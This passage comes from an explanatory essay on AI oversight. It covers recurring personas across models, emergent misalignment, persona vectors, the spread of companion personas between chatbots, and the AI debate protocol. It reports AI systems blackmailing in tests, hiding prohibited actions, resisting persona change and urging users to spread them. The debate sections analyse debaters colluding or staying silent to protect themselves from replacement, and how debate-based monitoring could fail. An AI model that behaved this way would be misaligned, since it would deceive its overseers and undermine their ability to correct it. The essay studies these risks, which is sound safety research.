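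Correlation also affects how much the developer learns from testing a single branch. Suppose the test is perfect and the branch passes. The chance that the other nine are all safe is then 63% if losses are independent, 91% if they mostly have a shared cause, and 100% if they occur together. If the branch fails, the chance that any particular sibling is safe drops from 90% to 46%, 10% or zero in the same three cases. The drop is steep even with independent losses, because the failure casts doubt on the parent. One failure is therefore a good reason to suspend approval of every branch until someone has tested each one.

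Developers will rarely know the correlation in advance, and training models the same way doesn't guarantee that it is high. Vo and colleagues trained eight teacher models identically except for the random seed, and all eight named owls in every answer to the test questions. But when the researchers asked them for lists of numbers, the share of answers that contained only numbers ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across the eight.

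## A persona that reappears in different models

A developer can record which model descends from which, but users never see that record. They see a character, and the same character can appear in models that share no weights, memory or owner. People who recognise it will tend to expect it to behave as they remember. How reasonable this expectation is depends on where a model's character comes from and how it reached the new model.

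### How text prediction produces a character

Much of the text that a model learns to predict in its first stage of training is by or about people, so predicting it accurately requires some grasp of what people want and know. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of the fact that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know this.

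In 2022 the writer Janus proposed an early theory, the simulator view, which treats the model as an engine that can produce any number of characters, each lasting only as long as the text requires. The theory fits a model that has completed only its first stage of training, but it explains less well why people who chat with Claude keep meeting much the same character.

The persona selection account keeps the idea that the model simulates characters and adds a reason for one character to dominate. Companies present a chat to the model as a script with two parts, a user and an Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's lines. Post-training rewards some lines and discourages others. According to Marks and colleagues, who don't claim the idea as their own, this training mainly refines the model's picture of who the Assistant is, and that character then explains most of what users see. Some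 odd habits of chatbots fit the account well. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why a developer would have rewarded such lines, but a model that builds its Assistant out of human characters might well produce them.

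A strict version of the account treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant. Let h be a type of character, x a request and y the response that training rewards. The probability of each type then changes by Bayes' rule:

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h)

In a hypothetical case, the Assistant starts with a 99% chance of being helpful and a 1% chance of being malicious. A helpful character puts a security hole into someone's code unasked once in 1,000 times, and a malicious one does so half the time. Training on one such example raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious from 1% to about 83%. If the user had asked for a security hole, perhaps to teach a class, both characters would have supplied one, and the example would not have changed the probabilities. Real training changes a model in far smaller steps, but experiments show the same contrast. When researchers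 rewrite the prompts so that the user requests insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious.

Marks and colleagues think the strict version goes somewhat too far, because the Assistant's preferences can show up where the Assistant isn't speaking. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a dice problem, which the model likes, and a plan to poison a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads", which meant the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants of the test, the same model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

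They are also unsure whether the character accounts for everything the system does. In one of their examples, a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The developer trains the model to answer well in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and nobody asks Alice, but the system misleads its users. An overseer who recognised both characters in a second model would still not know how that model switches between them.

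### Evidence inside the models

In 2025 Jan Betley was training a model to write insecure code for an unrelated experiment and happened to ask it about its own alignment. It answered that it was misaligned. Betley and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Beckmann and Butlin report that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers on 50% of the test questions, including anti-human views and violent recommendations, while controls trained on secure code gave none. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from one narrow task "emergent misalignment".

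Six thousand code samples can't have taught the model what a villain thinks about politics or medicine. It must have learned that earlier, and training on the samples made it easier to elicit. Researchers later found a feature inside GPT-4o that became more active after this kind of training. Strengthening the feature increased the bad behaviour, and weakening the feature reduced it. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, as one would expect if the training had moved the Assistant towards a type of character the model had learned in pretraining.

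Chen and colleagues (2025) approached the matter from the other side and looked for character traits directly. They prompted a model to display a trait, such as flattery, then prompted it to suppress the trait, and compared its activations. In simplified form, the persona vector v for the trait is the difference between the two averages:

v = (mean activations with the trait) − (mean activations without it)

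Adding a multiple of v to the activations as the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Chen and colleagues found vectors for seven traits, including evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up, in two small open models. They could also use the vectors to predict how a model's personality would shift after narrow fine-tuning. Several of the traits tend to change together during training, though, so they aren't fully independent.

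More recent experiments suggest that a persona affects more than tone. Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much it likes a task. For the ordinary assistant, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up passwords). When the model takes on an evil persona, the same signal is strong for phishing. Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 600 short exchanges in which it claimed to be conscious, and it then expressed a dislike of monitoring, a wish for autonomy and resistance to having its persona changed. Traits seem to occur together, so an overseer who sees one familiar trait in a new model has some reason to test for the others.

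Researchers can't search directly for one model's persona inside another, because a persona vector is a list of numbers that has meaning only for the network it came from. They can still compare how different networks arrange their personas, as Lu and colleagues (2026) did with 275 roles in three open models. Four dimensions captured 70% of the variation among the roles in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The main dimension runs from teachers and librarians, who resemble the usual assistant, to ghosts and demons. The roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between the models, and a version of it was already present before post-training.

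That is good evidence that models from different companies have a similar place for an assistant, but weaker evidence that the assistant has the same character in each. The next dimension separated collective from individual characters in Qwen and Llama, but informal from systematic ones in Gemma. Two assistants could also be at the same end of the main axis and disagree about, say, whether to report a customer's fraud.

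A persona can also be shallower in one model than in another. Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) found that a model convincingly playing a historical figure such as Charles Darwin mostly keeps its internal record of what is true, whereas emergent misalignment changes that record more widely. Other researchers compared two versions of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. An assistant acting the part still refused harmful requests, but a model in which they had induced the character more deeply did not refuse them. The two might sound alike in ordinary conversation, so an overseer who identifies a persona by its style can miss the most important difference, which is whether the model refuses harmful requests.

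### How a persona gets from one model to another

The most orderly route is inherited training, in which a developer repeats the training that produced the old model's character on a new model. Anthropic has a written constitution that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has applied training methods based partly on this document to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, with improved behaviour. This is only indirect evidence that the character recurs, because the improvements are on safety tests and a model can become safer without becoming more like its predecessor. A direct test would train two unrelated base models on the same character documents, then ask judges to pick the matching pair from transcripts that included several decoy characters. Inheritance can also happen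 by accident when a new model learns from an old one's outputs, as the experiments on subliminal learning show.

A persona can also recur because a later model is trained on text about it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin speaking German, but the model responded in German when told to respond as Pangolin. Tice and colleagues (2026) used general descriptions of AIs instead of a named character. When they increased the share of pretraining text that describes AIs behaving either badly or well, the finished assistants' behavior shifted in the same direction.

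Anthropic has used this route deliberately. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, then on a small set of ordinary chats. The share of runs in which the model used blackmail in a fictional test fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

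These experiments show that text about a character can change a model's behavior, but the researchers wrote plenty of text for that purpose. The experiments don't show that an existing chatbot's personality has reappeared in an unrelated model because people wrote about it online. Marks and colleagues say that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence current personas, but they give no measurements. Their clearest example of a character drawn from training text involves fiction. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning to mention a secret goal, the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories and essays about AI takeover. Its post-training is unlikely to have encouraged that goal.

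The remaining route is through users, who carry prompts or transcripts from one model to another. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) is the best-known description of this, based on a manual search through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. Lopez found people who believed they had awakened an entity in their chatbot and who then posted on its behalf, often about spirals, recursion and AI rights. There were almost no such cases before January 2025. They rose sharply at the start of April and fell in August, when OpenAI took the model behind most of them offline for a few days.

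These users exchange two types of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a persona of this general kind, and a "spore" is a longer file that defines a particular persona so that it can return in another chat or model. Lopez reports that users fairly commonly move their personas to other companies' models, often at the chatbot's suggestion, and that most large models will keep such a persona going once it has started. Some users also publish long manifestos that they say are meant to get into the training data of future models, which would combine this route with the previous one.

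Lopez's reports are strong evidence that people move personas between models, but much weaker evidence about what appears in the new model. The sample consists of people who post in public, so it can't show how often this happens among all users, and it includes few full transcripts. Lopez tried several seeds on ChatGPT 5 and got a persona with "the right sort of vibe" about half the time, but nobody else judged the results, and Lopez describes no control prompts. No one asked a persona the same set of questions before and after it moved.

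Almost all the cases also began with a single model, ChatGPT 4o. Lopez suspects that the common themes mostly arose independently, and points to users who were upset to find that others had "their" insights. But thousands of users talking to the same weights could easily get the same themes because one model was behaving consistently, just as instances in separate conversations make the same mistakes. Only the personas that users moved to another model, or that arose separately in models with different weights, are recurrences in the sense used here, and those cases are the least documented.

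One reader objected that Lopez had left out what the users believe. Someone who studied Christianity purely as a text that gets people to copy it would miss that Christians think it is true. On this view, people who spread these personas may be acting out of misguided kindness towards what they take to be a trapped mind. Lopez agreed that many of them mean well but replied that their motives don't settle whether the personas harm them. If users preserve a persona because of what they believe about it, an overseer who changes one model won't stop them from taking it to the next.

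*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay on the same reports, compares the persona to a symptom and the underlying pattern of text to a virus. A kind and honest character might then be the visible effect of text that harms users as it spreads, much as a sincere person can forward a chain letter. If so, a persona's presence everywhere would not be evidence that it wants to be everywhere, nor would its good intentions be evidence that its spread is harmless.

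The essay has no new data, but it makes predictions. Texts that spread through a long private relationship should become fairly mild, because they depend on the user staying well enough to keep talking. Texts that spread by getting into training data have no such limit, since the user only has to upload them once. It would count against the theory if the personas still all looked alike in late 2026, or if single personas commonly spread in several ways at once. Lopez's users, who share seeds, trade spores and write manifestos, already come close to the second case.

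### When two appearances are one persona

When people say the same persona has appeared in two models, they may mean that the two personas resemble each other, that one came from the other, or that both have the same goals. These usually occur together in humans, but in models one can easily occur without the others.

Imagine that a seed company runs a gardening adviser named Ida, who is patient, has a dry sense of humour, and tries to help each customer's garden thrive. Three more advisers appear later, each on a different developer's model. The company makes Nell by fine-tuning a new model on Ida's conversations and then rewarding it for selling fertiliser, so Nell sounds just like Ida but recommends products that nobody needs. For professional growers, the company makes Otto from the same conversations. Otto is curt and formal, but tries as hard as Ida to help gardens thrive. A rival company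 makes Vera. Its staff have never heard of Ida, but the instructions they wrote happened to produce an adviser with the same patience, dry humour and aim.

| Adviser | Resembles Ida | Descends from Ida | Shares Ida's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nell | Yes | Yes | No |
| Otto | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vera | Yes | No | Yes |

A regular customer would probably say that Nell is Ida again, at least until the fertiliser arrived. Vera is the clearest recurring persona because she matches Ida in both traits and apparent values, but she has no connection with Ida.

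An overseer is better off asking how the answer will be used. If Ida turns out to have recommended a weedkiller that poisons ponds, the company should check Nell and Otto first, because both learned from her conversations. It needs to check Vera only if she relies on the same faulty source. Customers deciding how far to trust an adviser will go by resemblance, which can mislead them, as Nell shows. If the worry is that one adviser might cover up another's mistakes, the overseer should ask whether the two have the same goal.

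As with the twins Anna and Betty, it is easy to misjudge whether two copies of a companion persona share a goal. Each copy might want only to keep its own user's attention, or both might want the persona to survive in some model. Only the second goal gives them a reason to cooperate. Lopez reports that some personas encouraged users to create more like them, which hints at the second goal. But these personas were writing for users who welcomed that message, so it is hard to tell whether they had a lasting goal or were playing a role.

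Causal descent is the easiest of the three to establish, at least for a developer with good records, but it is also the least likely to be documented by users who swap prompts. A fixed set of questions can test resemblance if it includes situations in which the character would have something to lose, since Nell and Ida would give identical answers about pruning roses.

### How far character training carries over

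Developers hope that a trained character will act consistently in situations its training didn't cover. If it does, reproducing the persona in a new model also reproduces some of its safety. The most detailed supporting evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer or sabotage a competitor's research.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well only reduced the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then trained the model on a small set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. This reduced the rate to around 1%, using about one twenty-eighth as much text as a larger set of dilemmas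 similar to the tests that had achieved the same result. The quality of the advice mattered, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

The advice conversations look nothing like the tests, so the success of training on them suggests that it changed something general. A comparison with an earlier release supports this. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas resembling the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer methods.

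Lindsey, who leads work at the same company and co-wrote the persona selection account, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The update states that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also cites recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide prohibited actions.

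The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Kutasov and colleagues were looking for methods that generalise, and they reported several that did as well as more obvious ones that didn't. Lindsey is describing what often happens. The Kutasov experiments also used small and mid-sized models and a limited set of tests, and the researchers say they have no systematic evidence about larger models. Lindsey's statement came seven months later, after more capable models had encountered unscripted situations. It is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, but it carries weight because Anthropic has little to gain from making it.

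In Kutasov and colleagues' results, good behaviour was partly attached to the name Claude. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. Even after the newer training, models gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and the gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5. If character training can fail to carry over to a differently named AI running on the same weights, an overseer can hardly assume that it will carry over to different weights because the name is the same.

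A developer could check this easily by giving every new model the same dilemmas under its usual name, under an unfamiliar name, and with no name. If the results differ, the developer has tested a character in one model, and the approval should specify both the character and the model. A customer who gives the assistant a new name and personality would then need another test, even though the weights haven't changed.

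## Debate and the need for two opposed players

In most recent experiments, both sides of an AI debate run on the same model, so they share the same weights, the same usual persona and probably many of the same blind spots. Whether this undermines the debate depends on the second debater's role, which the proofs behind the scheme define fairly precisely.

### The game and its complexity theorem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two debaters, Alice and Bob. Both see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses. After training, the developer can use the answers without running the debate.

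Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument from an enormous tree of possible ones, but if both debaters play well, the result of that line is evidence about the whole tree. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether it is.

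Their theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length). Alice tries to make H output 1, for "yes", and Bob tries to make it output 0. Alice can force a win on question q exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

In words, Alice can make an opening statement and then answer whatever Bob replies, turn after turn, so that H finally outputs "yes". Without debaters, H can answer only questions in the class P. If one debater gives H a solution to check, it can answer questions in the class NP. With two opposed debaters and a polynomial number of turns, it can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

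Counting the primes below a huge number is one such problem. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge follows its rule without error. It also assumes that Bob is trying to get a "no", which the ∀ signs in the formula express. If Bob wanted Alice to win, he would choose replies that helped her, and every ∀ would become another ∃. The judge could then decide only problems in NP, as with a single debater. In the prime example, it would accept any false total that Bob chose not to challenge.

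Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but objected that the debaters could then collude on consistent lies. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) nevertheless criticises their 2018 paper for mentioning the zero-sum rule only briefly and never analysing the game it creates.

### Two later protocols

Real debaters have limited computing power, and arguing honestly might take more than they have. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. When an AI drafts a contract, for example, a person might have to judge only a few sentences of it.

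Their guarantee has two halves:

- If the claim is true, an honest Alice gets the judge to accept it with probability at least c, which is above one half, whatever Bob does.
- If the claim is false, an honest Bob keeps the probability of acceptance to at most s, which is below one half, whatever Alice does.

Each half assumes one honest debater, so neither covers a false claim that Bob has decided to let through. Competition also matters because the classic theorems, which let a weak judge check a single powerful prover, fail when the computation depends on human judgements that nobody can write down as a formula. The 2023 protocols handle such computations by making two provers compete.

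The second prover doesn't always have to be a separate party, though. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that if the honest opponent is efficient, the debate reduces to a protocol with one prover and the same guarantees, presumably because the judge can do the opponent's work itself. But someone still has to do that work, and even when it is "efficient" in this sense, it can be far more than a person could do in an afternoon.

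Debate can also fail when a debater makes an obfuscated argument, which breaks a false claim into parts without the opponent being able to find which part is false. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't prime. Alice splits the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these statements is false, but to find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, which neither debater can do in reasonable time, so he loses even though he knows Alice is wrong.

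Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks the subclaim where she thinks Bob is furthest off, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
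4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until a person can judge what remains.

Alice's reward grows with the size of Bob's error, provided she got its direction right, and Bob receives the negative of her total. Bob doesn't know which of the ten ranges contains the factor, so he can give each statement a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true statement, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points, so the trick earns her very little.

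The protocol favours honest answers only if Alice can break the question into parts that she can answer, and if the conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on them. A number ρ measures this. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. For a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4. (A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the original definition.) Let d be the number of levels of subclaims. An honest Alice can then expect a payoff of at least

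1 / ρ^(d+1)

With ρ = 4 and one level, that is 1/16, or 0.0625. If Alice answers correctly only 60% of the time, some Bob can hold her average to 0.6 × 0.0625 = 0.0375, plus an error that shrinks as Bob computes more. Honesty gives Alice a higher average as long as she faces that Bob.

The proof constructs this Bob by repeatedly querying Alice and adjusting his probabilities until she can't tell them from the true answers. He is therefore largely Alice herself, run many times with her reward negated, so he doesn't have to be a different mind, but he does have to play against her. The companion theorem, which limits how often a trained Alice answers wrongly, applies only when Bob's play is close to the best available reply to hers.

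### One person's two hands

Kulveit doubts that zero-sum rewards are enough to make two debaters real opponents, because game theory's predictions depend on who the players are. In his example, one person fences with a toothpick in each hand, and each hand scores a point for every hit. The game is zero-sum on paper, but the person knows too much about both hands to do more than stage a fight. If two debaters were like this, the judge would be watching a staged debate.

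The person with the toothpicks doesn't care which hand wins, so the score doesn't describe what the person wants. A debater might likewise care about its opponent's reward as well as its own. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, and a debater gives weight w to its opponent's reward. Because the opponent's reward is always the negative of its own, it values an outcome at

own reward + w × (−own reward) = (1 − w) × own reward

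Now suppose Bob is losing, but could win by exposing a flaw in Alice's argument. This would cost him 0.5, perhaps in effort, or in something he wants outside the debate. Going from −1 to 1 is worth 2(1 − w) to him, so he exposes the flaw only if

2(1 − w) > 0.5, which means w < 0.75

Bob would keep quiet only if he cared about Alice's reward at least three-quarters as much as his own. The zero-sum rule can therefore still work when Bob cares a good deal about Alice's reward, provided that exposing a flaw takes little from his own. If it takes 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.95, but if it takes 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.25. If the players were like one person's two hands, w, the weight Bob gives Alice's reward relative to his own, would be 1, and any deduction would be enough to keep him quiet.

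Kulveit also worries that similar systems could coordinate without messages, each using itself to predict the other. This worry applies to debaters too. Suppose two copies of a selfish debater (w = 0) meet in many debates. In each debate, one copy, chosen at random, is winning with a flawed argument. The other can expose the flaw, but doing so lowers its score by 0.5. If both always expose flaws, each copy scores 0.5 in half of its debates and −1 in the other half, an average of −0.25. If both always keep quiet, the average is 0. A copy that expects the other to make the same choice does better by keeping quiet.

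Let k be the amount by which a copy's decision to expose flaws raises, in its own estimate, the probability that its twin will do so too. Exposing flaws then changes its average payoff by

½ × (2 − 0.5) − ½ × 2k = 0.75 − k

The break-even point is again 0.75. In this game, a selfish debater that believes in a strong enough link with its twin behaves exactly like one that cares about its twin.

The calculation rests on two assumptions that may not hold for current models. The debater has to optimize its reward across many debates, because in any single debate, exposing the flaw is worth 1.5. It also has to treat its own choice as evidence of its twin's, which many decision theorists consider a mistake. None of the debate experiments described below measured w or k.

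### The reply from training

The strongest reply to Kulveit is that training can create opposition without two selves, because it rewards each role separately. Whenever Bob's output beats Alice's, training makes that kind of output more likely when the model plays Bob, even if the same weights also play Alice. AlphaZero, the board-game program, learned by playing against itself in this way, and nobody suspects it of losing on purpose. Irving and colleagues chose identical weights for both debaters because if Alice were much stronger, she may be able to tell lies that Bob can't refute.

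Google DeepMind has since tested the reply on a capable model, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The team trained one Gemini model to play both Alice, who solved a maths problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker Gemini model, which didn't change during training, judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share r of votes that went to her, Bob's was 1 − r, and both rewards updated the same weights.

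One version of Bob's prompt asked him to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions. He often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did, and he attacked and nitpicked as much as a Bob whose prompt asked for the strongest case against Alice. Another prompt told Alice to give wrong answers. She complied at first, then went back to solving the problems correctly because that won more debates.

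That is good evidence that separate rewards can turn one set of weights into two opponents. The effect on accuracy was smaller:

| Method of training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Weak judge, with debate | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the correct answers. It also kept accuracy near its peak, while the model without a critic got steadily better at persuading the judge to accept wrong answers. Critics that didn't learn alongside Alice gave no benefit.

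Opposed rewards made the debaters compete, but not always fairly. Bob won nearly every debate by writing very long criticisms until the researchers limited their length. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debaters will probably exploit the judge by default. They also describe their misleading prompts as a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than bad aims acquired in training, which they didn't test.

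### After training ends

Every debate in training ends in a reward, but there may be no reward once the system is in use. In the 2023 scheme, both debaters keep running after the developer releases the system, without a person judging them. The user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw, and only behavior learned in training leads Bob to do so.

The reply therefore holds only if those habits last. They could fail in situations that training never covered, especially if a debater suddenly has more to lose by speaking up. A Bob who reliably exposed errors in maths might not expose an error if doing so would lead the developer to replace both debaters. In the example, his w might be unchanged while his loss from speaking up has risen from 0.1 to 1.5.

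Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, deal with this by never ending the training. They imagine a company that uses two copies of a model for research. One copy advises the staff, and the other runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. Debates continue to check the answers and actions of both copies, and the company regularly retrains them on the results. Their argument for safety includes these conditions:

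- Training has brought the debaters close to the best play available.
- Neither debater is avoiding strategies that training would have rewarded.
- Retraining happens often enough, and reaches every copy.
- The adviser and the research agent don't secretly coordinate.
- A small number of wrong answers can't cause great harm.

The second condition is the weakest. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for checking it but say nobody yet knows how to do so reliably. One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back in the original training. The same test could reveal that Bob had been going easy on her, since he would win more often once he tried harder. But it would miss this if he kept holding back during the extra training.

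The first condition requires only that neither debater could expect to do better with a different overall policy, so it concerns averages over many debates. A developer could meet it and still find some debates in which Bob stays silent when he shouldn't, which is why the last condition matters so much. Buhl and colleagues offer only initial ideas for settings where one bad decision could be disastrous, and they expect the argument to be much harder to defend there.

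### What other experiments compared

Debate can help even when nothing makes the debaters disagree. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one strong model propose solutions to coding and logic problems and also act as the critic. They did no training, and the critic was free to agree. The judge's score gave equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding a critic raised that score by 7 to 16 percentage points, compared with hearing only the proposer. The other two pairings showed no effect.

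The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The benefit seems to come more from a competent second opinion than from a contest. These results cover only five pairings, so the pattern could easily be different elsewhere.

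*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and 507 human judges across five experiments. The topics were unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single expert assigned to one side made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

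Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the only attempt covered here to train debaters with separate weights. They tried prover-estimator debate on reading questions, using two copies of a Llama model that started out identical and then learned separately. The debaters fell into uninformative strategies. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and the way such models learn, and deny that scale alone explains the failure. But the model had only about a billion parameters, and they rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities, whereas in the theorem, its reward is the negative of the prover's. The result therefore suggests that the protocol is hard to train, but doesn't refute the theorem.

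| Experiment | Same weights for both debaters? | Opposed rewards in training? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Modest gain in accuracy, and less exploitation of the judge |
| Elasky and colleagues | Yes | No training | Helped the judge in three of five pairings |
| Carro and colleagues | Yes | No training | Helped human judges, mixed for AI judges |
| Guan and Hou | At the start only | Not strictly | Debaters settled into uninformative strategies |

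These results add to a fairly mixed record. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported gains on reading questions where the judge saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill between overseer and AI, but all four games did worse as the AI got stronger.

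None of the four experiments in the table varied only whether the debaters shared weights, so they can't show how much difference sharing weights makes. A direct test would train four pairs of debaters, one for each combination of shared or separate weights and opposed or common rewards. The researchers would then plant flaws they know Bob can find, and count how often he mentions them. If the reply from training is right, the rewards should affect that count a great deal and sharing weights should hardly affect it.

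### Debate with a swarm, a fork and a recurring persona

For the audit, the scheme's promise could be that if Alice's answer is wrong and Bob can find a flaw the judge would recognise, the judge will hear about it. The proofs require Bob to gain from Alice's defeat, so the two must not share a reward, but they don't require Alice and Bob to have different weights or pretraining.

A swarm can break the promise by giving the debaters a shared reward. Suppose Alice and Bob belong to a team of coding agents, and each member gets a bonus b when the customer accepts the team's work. If Bob exposes a flaw in Alice's patch, he gains 2, minus the usual 0.5, but loses the bonus. Even if he has no concern for Alice, he speaks up only if b is below 1.5. If the whole team received a single score, as in the training of Avalon-M1, Bob would have no individual reward to offset the lost bonus. A shared score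 does no harm if it depends on whether the work is correct, but then the developer can already check the work and hardly needs a debate.

Shared memory is less of a problem when the game is strictly zero-sum. Irving and colleagues note that debaters might use information from past debates, but this doesn't change the best way to play, since neither can gain without the other losing. That argument fails if the debaters share a team bonus, and they can then use a shared notes folder to agree on results in advance. The July agents settled on a common project in a few days with only a message board. A developer who wants a real debate inside a team should therefore exclude the debaters from the team's bonus and shared memory.

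More debaters can also be an advantage. Irving and colleagues suggest using a new pair at every step, because a new debater has no reason to defend a lie told by an earlier one on the same side. But the judge then has to score each step separately, which is much harder than picking an overall winner, just as a beginner can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

If the software forks a conversation just after Alice has chosen her answer, and one branch becomes Bob, he starts with her whole context and perhaps with a plan she hasn't written down. Irving and colleagues would welcome this, since they proposed letting each debater see the other's earlier activations. This would create "one agent competing against itself", so that deliberate lies would be trivial to discover. The toothpicks suggest that the same knowledge would make a real contest harder to get. Both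 can be true, because access to Alice's activations helps Bob detect a lie but gives him no reason to report it.

Bob may also have inherited Alice's mistakes, and a debater who believes a false statement won't challenge it, however much he wants to win. If the developer fine-tunes the two branches separately, their abilities can also diverge. The 2025 theorem allows Bob only somewhat more computation than Alice, and after an update that improves Alice alone, he could need more than that to counter her. Results from the original pair may not hold after either debater is updated, so the developer should test the pair again.

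Using models with different weights does not guarantee opposition, because the same persona can recur in both. A developer might take Alice from one company and Bob from another and still get much the same helpful, agreeable character on both sides. Carro and colleagues addressed a similar problem between two copies of Claude by making each debater stick to an assigned line of argument, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position. Such agreement is harmless when the shared position is true, and the original game allows it, but when the position is false, the judge hears two apparently independent debaters supporting it.

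Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that opposed rewards can override a persona that comes from a prompt, but nobody has shown that they can override one trained into both models. A developer could test this by planting flaws and raising the penalty for exposing them, for example by deducting points for every extra statement. The penalty at which Bob stops exposing flaws gives a rough estimate of w. If he stops at 0.5 against a debater with his own persona, but only at 1.5 against one with a different persona, the shared persona is weakening the debate, even if the two models have no weights in common.

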